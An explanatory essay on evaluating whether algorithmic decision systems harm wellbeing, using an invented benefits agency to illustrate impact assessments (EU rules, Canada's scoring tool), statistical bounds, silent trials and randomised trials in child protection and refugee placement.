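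According to the text from the Council of the European Union (2026), the rules will apply to systems already in use when the duty begins only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that switched on its system in November 2027 could therefore decide claims for another 32 months after the duty begins before it had to comply. At 50,000 claims a year, that is about 133,000 claims. EDRi, a group of digital rights organisations, objects in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that this gives developers a reason to get their systems onto the market before the deadline.

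The amendments also let an organisation fill in parts of its assessment by referring to the one it has already done under data protection law. This saves copying and is harmless where the two cover the same ground. The campaigners worry that organisations will refer to the data protection assessment for everything. In their experience, most of those assessments focus on data security. In its data protection assessment, the agency might confirm that it encrypts medical reports but never mention that the form leaves out bad days, because that omission doesn't involve misuse of data.

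### Canada's score

Canada's federal government goes further by turning the answers into a score, which determines the safeguards a department must provide. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. The department completes the questionnaire when design begins and again before the system goes into use, then reviews it on a schedule, much as the ICO recommends.

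The raw score is the risk points as a percentage of the maximum. The tool deducts 15% from the raw score if the department earns at least 80% of the points for mitigation. Otherwise, the raw score stays the same.

Suppose a Canadian version of the agency has a raw score of 56% and passes the mitigation threshold:

final score = 56% × (1 − 0.15) = 47.6%

That moves the system from level III, "high impact", to level II, "moderate impact". It would still be in level II even if the tool took off 15 percentage points instead. The table shows how the two levels differed under the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since amended.

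| Level | Final score | Who may make the final decision | Special approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | The system | None |
| II | 26–50% | The system | None |
| III | 51–75% | A person | The head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so a department with 61 points for mitigation gets no reduction and a department with 62 gets all of it. Under the 2023 text, one extra point, perhaps for better paperwork on data quality, would have allowed the agency to refuse claims without a person deciding them. By adding other safeguards, the agency could have gained permission to drop human decision-making, which may be the most important safeguard.

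The points also show what the tool's designers thought important. Questions about data carry up to 55 risk points, slightly more than the 52 for the system's effects on people. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that earned no points for it could still score 67, or 87%, and get the reduction. A claimant might disagree with these weights, but she can look them up and challenge them, which she can't do with an official's general impression that a project is low-risk.

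### Who checks the answers

The department that wants the system also fills in the questionnaire. Under the instructions, it must choose the option with the lowest score when it doesn't know the answer to a question. This denies the department credit for safeguards it isn't sure of, but it can also reward ignorance of risks. A department that has never looked into how its system treats disabled people may get a lower risk score than one that looked and found a problem.

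Peer review by outside experts provides some check on the assessment. According to the Government of Canada (2025), reviewers evaluate whether the assessment and its supporting documents are accurate, technically sound and ethical. The department must publish the review or a summary before it uses the system. But these requirements apply only from level II upwards, so a department that scores its own system at level I need not have outside experts check that score. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps manage employment insurance work put the tool at level I, with a raw score of 30 points, and list no requirement for peer review or for notice to claimants. That may well be the right level, since officers recalculate a claim if the client enquires about it.

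It is hard to tell whether the assessments change any projects, because departments publish the final version, which they complete after building the system. If the first version had led a department to redesign its form, the published one would show only the better form. If the department had abandoned the project, there might be nothing to publish. Publishing the first version as well would let outsiders compare the two. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the officials in charge call the tool a work in progress and have revised its questions and scoring, but these revisions don't show that the assessments improve systems.

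Robodebt suggests that an assessment an organisation completes itself is easiest to evade when it matters most. The Australian officials who left the income averaging and the legal problem out of a Cabinet proposal could have left them out of an impact assessment too. To catch the omission, someone outside the project would have had to know what was missing.

There is better evidence that outside measurement changes what organisations do. Wang and colleagues note that organisations shut down many decision-making systems after researchers or journalists revealed how the systems actually performed. One example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the American company Epic supplied to hundreds of hospitals. Epic had claimed that, given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who wouldn't, the tool would score the first higher between 76% and 83%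 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In 2021, independent researchers measured 63%. After their study and a series of news reports, Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

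## What would show that an AI system does not harm wellbeing?

Independent researchers could check Epic's claim about its sepsis tool because the company had given a number. The ICO has in mind a much broader assurance, that the use of AI "will not harm or impair" people's wellbeing.

No organisation could show that its AI system does not harm wellbeing if that means nobody will ever be worse off. The invented agency's system will get some claims wrong, and some of those mistakes will hurt people. The agency's hundred officers couldn't have promised that nobody would be worse off either.

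The agency can support a narrower claim, such as "Among claimants whose condition varies from day to day, the share who lose a carer after a wrong refusal is at most one percentage point higher when the AI system decides than when officers decide." This claim puts a limit on the risk, compares it with a stated alternative, and specifies whom it covers. Others could test it and find it false.

### The ICO's six aims

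The ICO doesn't say how to measure its six aims for individual wellbeing. The table gives some examples of what the agency could try.

| Aim, in brief | What the agency could measure | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Physical, emotional and mental integrity | Hospital admissions, and answers to a depression questionnaire | Distress that people hide |
| Free and informed decisions about one's own life | Whether refused claimants can say why, and what they can do next | Whether they had a real choice |
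| Autonomy and self-expression | How often something a claimant said changed the decision | People who never tried to say anything |
| Flourishing and pursuing one's own plans | Whether claimants did what they had hoped to do that year | Plans they had already given up |
| A private life independent of technology's effects | How many claimants avoid ordinary activities for fear of losing support | Habits that changed without their noticing |
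| Contributing to one's social groups and community | Hours of work, volunteering and caring for others | Whether the contribution was their own choice |

The first aim is the easiest to measure because hospitals already keep records. For most of the others, the agency would have to ask people, and the answers depend on how it words the questions.

### Three accounts of wellbeing

What counts as harm also depends on what wellbeing is. Philosophers commonly distinguish three accounts, which Derek Parfit set out in 1984. On the first, a person's life goes well to the extent that it feels good to her, so a refused claim harms her through the worry, pain or loneliness it causes. On the second, her life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. If she wanted a person to decide her claim and software decided it, she has lost something even if she never finds out. On the third, some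 things, such as health, friendship and control over her own life, are good for her whether or not she enjoys or wants them.

These accounts differ on how much a loss harms someone who adapts to it. A man who wrongly loses his support may stop going out, get used to it, and tell a survey a year later that he is content and wants nothing more. On the experience account, he has suffered little lasting harm. The same is true on a simple preference account, although many of its defenders would ask what he would want if he knew what he was missing. On the objective account, he has lost company and freedom of movement, however he feels. The risk of that account is that officials who decide what is good for disabled people may wrongly conclude that a contented life is a bad one.

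*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which people did small online jobs for either an AI manager or a human one. The researchers found no significant differences in performance, motivation, perceived fairness or willingness to continue. In a survey from the same study, however, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. Someone who judges wellbeing only by experience could conclude that the AI manager did no harm, while someone who judges it by preferences would want to know why so many people objected.

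The agency can start testing before it settles this. It can define "serious harm" as something that normally counts as harm under all three accounts, such as an eviction, or a hospital admission after a claimant loses her carer. Where the accounts differ, it should report the results under each one separately, because a single wellbeing score would hide the difference.

### No serious harm in 3,000 cases

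Suppose the agency tries its system on 3,000 claims and none leads to serious harm. If the risk for each claim is *p*, the chance of seeing no harm at all is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% when *p* is 0.1%, and smaller when *p* is higher. Statisticians therefore call 0.1% the 95% upper bound. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same answer:

upper bound = 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

people harmed in a year, at that rate = 0.001 × 50,000 = 50

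In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. A surgeon with no deaths in 60 operations can't exclude a death rate of 5%.

In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that using the bound as a cautious estimate can backfire in later calculations. They advise people to be "candid" rather than "conservative" and use everything they know. If the agency's earlier knowledge were equivalent to seeing one serious harm in 2,000 similar cases, adding 3,000 cases without harm would give an estimate of one in 5,000, or ten people a year. The agency could reasonably plan for ten and still tell the public that it can't exclude 50.

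Both figures assume that the agency found out what happened to everyone. If it couldn't reach 300 of the 3,000 claimants and ten of them had been seriously harmed, the true rate in the trial would be 0.33%, more than three times the supposed upper bound. Claimants who are too ill to answer the telephone are also the most likely to have been harmed.

The bound is also much weaker for small groups. About 150 of the 3,000 claimants would have variable conditions, and finding no harm among 150 people gives an upper bound of 2%. The agency decides 2,500 claims a year from people with variable conditions, so all 50 of the harms it can't rule out could fall on them.

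### Comparing two ways of deciding

More often, some harm occurs whoever decides, and the agency needs to know whether the system makes it more common. If 2% of claimants suffer a certain harm when officers decide, a rise to 3% would mean 500 more people a year. The number of claims the agency needs in each group to detect that rise is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 3,800

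The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, which statisticians call its power. With only 500 claims in each group, its power would be about one in six. An agency that ran the smaller trial and announced "no significant difference" would have shown very little. It should decide in advance how large a rise it would accept, then check whether the results exclude anything larger.

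A test needs far fewer cases to detect a very large effect. If the system wrongly refuses four in five people with variable conditions, a test on 20 of their claims would show about 16 wrong refusals, while officers would wrongly refuse one or none.

A trial can also find an improvement that hides a serious harm. In this example, the system reduces the total number of people harmed by 100:

| | Harmed when officers decide | Harmed when the system decides |
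|---|---|---|
| 47,500 other claimants | 950 (2%) | 760 (1.6%) |
| 2,500 claimants with variable conditions | 50 (2%) | 140 (5.6%) |
| All 50,000 | 1,000 (2%) | 900 (1.8%) |

The risk for people with variable conditions has nearly tripled. The agency will see this only if it has decided to analyse their results separately and has included enough of them. Even then, gains and losses within the group can cancel out. If the system spares 50 people and harms 50 others with the same diagnosis, the group's rate stays the same. No trial can identify these people, because nobody can experience the outcome both with and without the system.

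### Tests before anyone receives a letter

Testing a system on old claims is cheap and puts nobody at risk, but it shows only how the system handles the data it was given. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how little such a test can show. The team had built a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which will need surgery. On the measure that Epic had used, where guessing scores 50%, the model scored 90% on images that hadn't been used to train it.

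They then ran a silent trial at their hospital, in which the model made predictions about new patients but the doctors treating them didn't see the predictions. The model's score fell to 50%, and at the chosen threshold it flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger on average, but correcting for age barely helped. The main problem was that the team had trained the model on JPEG images and the new ones were PNGs. After they converted the images, the score rose to about 85%, and an updated model reached about 91% in a second silent trial. The fault hadn't affected any infant's treatment.

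The benefits agency could run its system alongside the officers for 5,000 claims without using the system's decisions. About 250 of the claims would involve variable conditions, and in the invented case the system would get 200 of these wrong while the officers got about ten wrong. A panel would have to phone claimants to find out which decisions were right. It should also check some claims on which the officers and the system agreed, since both might have relied on the same incomplete form.

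Even medicine has no accepted way to run such trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review led by the university's researchers found that silent trials varied greatly and that some used measures with no clinical value.

A silent trial also can't measure harm to wellbeing, because nobody receives the system's decisions. It counts mistakes but doesn't show how they would affect people. Historical records have a similar gap. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) considers whether an algorithm would allocate rental assistance better than the existing process. The records show who became homeless after receiving help, but not whether they would have become homeless without it.

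The researchers therefore plan to make one list of candidates with the algorithm and another with the existing process, then choose at random who on each list receives help. If people who miss out become homeless more often on the algorithm's list than on the other, the algorithm is better at finding people at risk. Comparing people who received help with those who didn't shows whether the help works. The experiment leaves some people without help, which is easier to defend when there isn't enough for everyone.

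### A randomised trial in child protection

When people are randomly assigned to have their cases handled with or without the system, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average, so a later difference in their health is probably due to the system. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports such a trial, which ran in one of Colorado's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022.

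In that county, teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate, and they investigate about 30%. The tool scored each child from 1 to 20 on the likelihood that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. It relied mainly on the family's history with child protection services and didn't use the new allegation. The trial covered 4,681 children and randomized by household whether a team could see the scores. The teams didn't have to use the scores, but their notes show that they did in at least 73% of cases.

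Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records, which the tool's developers did not have. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into an index, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores the teams could see. That is about a ninth of the difference between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who didn't. Admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per hundred children.

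The teams achieved this by choosing differently among children with similar scores. They did not investigate more families, or investigate high-scoring children more often. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm than those not investigated when teams had no scores, and investigators found injuries on more of the children they visited. The teams' notes also referred more often to custody, siblings and recent changes. Grimon and Mills suggest that with the score, the teams didn't have to search through a family's history and could think about the new allegation in light of it.

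The results leave considerable uncertainty, which matters for a claim about harm. The reported margins of error give these 95% ranges:

| Hospital admissions | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 21% fewer | 43% fewer to 2% more |
| Cases that doctors recorded as maltreatment | 16% fewer | 71% fewer to 40% more |

The trial is therefore good evidence that the tool didn't noticeably increase injuries. It can't rule out a large rise in hospital admissions recorded as maltreatment, because these were rare. It also included too few children to detect even a substantial change in how many went into foster care. The most striking result, a 60% fall in the number of children in the worst 1% of the index, came from an analysis the researchers hadn't registered beforehand.

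The results for small groups are weaker still. Without the scores, teams investigated Black children with low predicted risk far more often than other low-risk children, and with the scores this difference largely disappeared. But only 170 children were Black, and some of the comparisons include little more than 20 of them. Harm also appeared to fall most among Black, Hispanic and low-income children and among girls, but these differences could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four groups together, but the researchers withdrew that result after finding a software error.

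The trial tested an algorithm that helped teams make decisions. Grimon and Mills couldn't let it decide alone, because the law requires teams to investigate some reports whatever the family's history. Their simulations suggest that the algorithm alone would have done no better at preventing harm and would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families. A benefits agency therefore can't cite this trial as evidence that refusing claims automatically is safe.

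The researchers also had no measure of how families experienced the investigations. They acknowledge that an investigation can be intrusive and traumatic, but a frightened parent appears in hospital records only if she becomes ill.

### After the launch

A trial's results may not last. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, tested an algorithm that recommends which Swiss canton a refugee should live in. Between January 2020 and June 2023, about 2,000 refugee families and individuals received either its recommendation or a random one that followed the same quotas. Over three years, adults given a random recommendation had a job in 22.3% of months, and the algorithm raised this by 2.2 percentage points. It had no clear effect on people who arrived in 2020 and 2021, probably because it had learned from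 the labour market before the pandemic, but it raised employment by 3.9 percentage points for those who arrived later. An evaluation that ended in 2021 would have missed the benefit, and a later shock could remove it.

An agency needs to keep measuring a system's effect on wellbeing for as long as it uses the system. Appeals are the cheapest source of information, but they come only from people who are well and confident enough to appeal. An increase in appeals might mean that decisions have got worse or that refusal letters have become clearer.

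The agency could learn more by telephoning a random sample of refused claimants each month. It could also send a random 5% of claims to officers as a comparison group. That would be 2,500 claims a year, which would take five officers at 3.2 hours per claim. The agency would then notice if the system began to do worse than the officers, and it would still employ people who knew how to decide a claim.

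This is probably more than most organisations do. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI in hospitals, found many recommendations on how to monitor AI systems and withdraw bad ones, but little direct evidence of how hospitals do either.

### Workers whose manager is an algorithm

Without a trial, researchers can still compare people who live with such systems to people who don't. *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* (Müller, Danailova and colleagues, 2026) does this for algorithmic management, in which software does part of a manager's job, using a telephone survey of 27,242 workers in 29 European countries. The survey asked workers whether their employer used digital devices to monitor them, to allocate their tasks or shifts automatically, or to have other people rate their performance. Just over half reported at least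 one of these, and 8% reported all three.

Each additional function went with 6–11% higher odds of a work-related health problem, after the researchers had allowed for age, education, time pressure, bullying and other differences. For stress, depression or anxiety the figure was 6%. If a worker's risk is 28% with none of the functions, three of them would raise it as follows:

odds with none = 0.28 ÷ 0.72 = 0.39

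odds with three = 0.39 × 1.06³ = 0.46

risk with three = 0.46 ÷ 1.46 ≈ 32%

That is four more people in every hundred. Monitoring was the only function associated with all five health problems in the study.

The survey can't show that the software caused the problems. Each worker answered it once, in spring 2022, and firms that monitor their staff closely may be worse employers in other ways. The questions cover simple scheduling software as well as AI.

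The analysis could also understate the harm, because Müller and colleagues adjusted for lack of autonomy at work, which may be one of the ways algorithmic management makes people ill. *The impact of perceived algorithmic management on employees' physical and mental health* reports that frustrated autonomy accounts statistically for a significant part of the link. If software makes a worker anxious by taking away her control over her day, comparing her only with people who have equally little control removes that part of the effect.

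### The IEEE standard

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, has published a standard for measuring AI's effects on wellbeing. IEEE explains that people had mostly judged AI by how much it adds to economic production, although it also affects their health and the environment. Musikanski, Havens and colleagues (2020) describe the standard in *IEEE 7010* as one of the first international ones on the social and ethical implications of AI.

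The standard, IEEE 7010-2020, recommends that developers identify a system's intended and unintended users and effects, consult the people concerned, and use established wellbeing indicators (IEEE, 2020). For the benefits agency, these indicators might include questions about life satisfaction, health and contact with other people. Including them would correct the common fault of measuring only speed, cost and accuracy.

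The standard is a recommended practice, so organisations can ignore it. Following it also doesn't show that a system is harmless, since an agency might consult widely, choose good indicators and still find that people are worse off. Without a comparison group, the agency couldn't tell whether a fall in life satisfaction came from the system or from something else, such as a hard winter.

General indicators can also miss serious harm to a small group. If 2,000 wrongly refused claimants each dropped two points on a ten-point scale of life satisfaction and nobody else changed, the average for all 50,000 would fall by only 0.08 points. An agency could easily treat that as noise. It would learn more by asking the refused claimants whether they had lost their carers.

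IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative*, a follow-up group, wants to help developers "provably align and prioritize the increase of human well-being". For the reasons above, most evidence is too weak to support the word "provably".

### Harms that trials miss

A trial can only find differences between its groups. In the Swiss experiment, one group's recommendations came from an algorithm and the other's from chance. The authorities didn't ask refugees in either group where they wanted to live, apart from narrow exceptions such as close family ties. A refugee who badly wanted to live near a friend in Geneva lost that choice in either group, so comparing the groups couldn't reveal the loss. The law also made it hard to move later. On a preference account of wellbeing, this lack of choice may have been the greatest harm in the procedure, though the existing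 policy caused it, not the algorithm.

The refugees also didn't know which kind of recommendation they had received, and a university ethics board waived the requirement for their consent because the trial was part of routine placement. The secrecy made scientific sense, since people who know which group they are in may behave differently. But people can't object to an algorithm they don't know about. One of the ICO's aims for society is for systems to encourage "all voices to be heard", and better employment figures don't measure whether that happened.

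It is easier to measure whether people feel heard than whether what they said affected the decision. If the benefits agency gave claimants a friendly voice assistant that listened to them for half an hour, they might rate it above a hurried officer even if nothing they said reached the decision, and a satisfaction survey would record an improvement. To find out whether what they said mattered, the agency would have to delete it from some files, run the claims again and count how often the result changed. Even this test wouldn't reassure someone who thinks that a person should listen to her before the state refuses her support.

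Some losses also develop too slowly for a trial to detect. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (2025) argues that when software replaces a supervisor, workers lose feedback and mentoring, and those whose contributions aren't counted risk poor evaluations. A young officer who never has a mentor may decide claims worse ten years later. Grimon and Mills also want longer studies of how such tools affect social workers' skills. The agency should therefore say which harms it hasn't measured, and let claimants and staff argue about whether those harms are acceptable.

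### Who should check the claim

The people who know a system best usually have a stake in the result. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 131 studies of 36 commercial AI products for analysing images of the eye. Only 38% of the studies were independent of the manufacturer, and seven products had no published peer-reviewed evidence. Official approval doesn't guarantee evidence of benefit. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that researchers had evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only three of the 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States.

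Neither trial was fully independent. The Swiss trial's lead researchers had introduced the method they were testing, but they registered their main analysis before they received the employment data, and the outcomes came from government records they didn't control. In Colorado, the tool's developers ran the random assignment and made a coding error that affected some of the children. Grimon and Mills disclosed the error and adjusted their analysis. These steps made it harder for anyone to choose a flattering result, but an evaluation by a team with no connection to either tool would have been more convincing.

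The agency could divide the work in a similar way. Claimants' organisations would help decide which harms to count and which groups to examine separately. Before the trial began, the agency would publish those choices and the largest increase in harm it would accept. Researchers whom neither the agency nor the developer could dismiss would analyse the results, using hospital and housing records as well as the agency's files. The regulator, or another body with power over the agency, would enforce the limit.

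They would also have to record exactly what they tested. Only 35 of the 131 studies of eye-imaging products reported which version of the software they used. If the agency's supplier replaces its model in April, a trial that ended in March will have tested a system that the agency no longer uses to decide claims.
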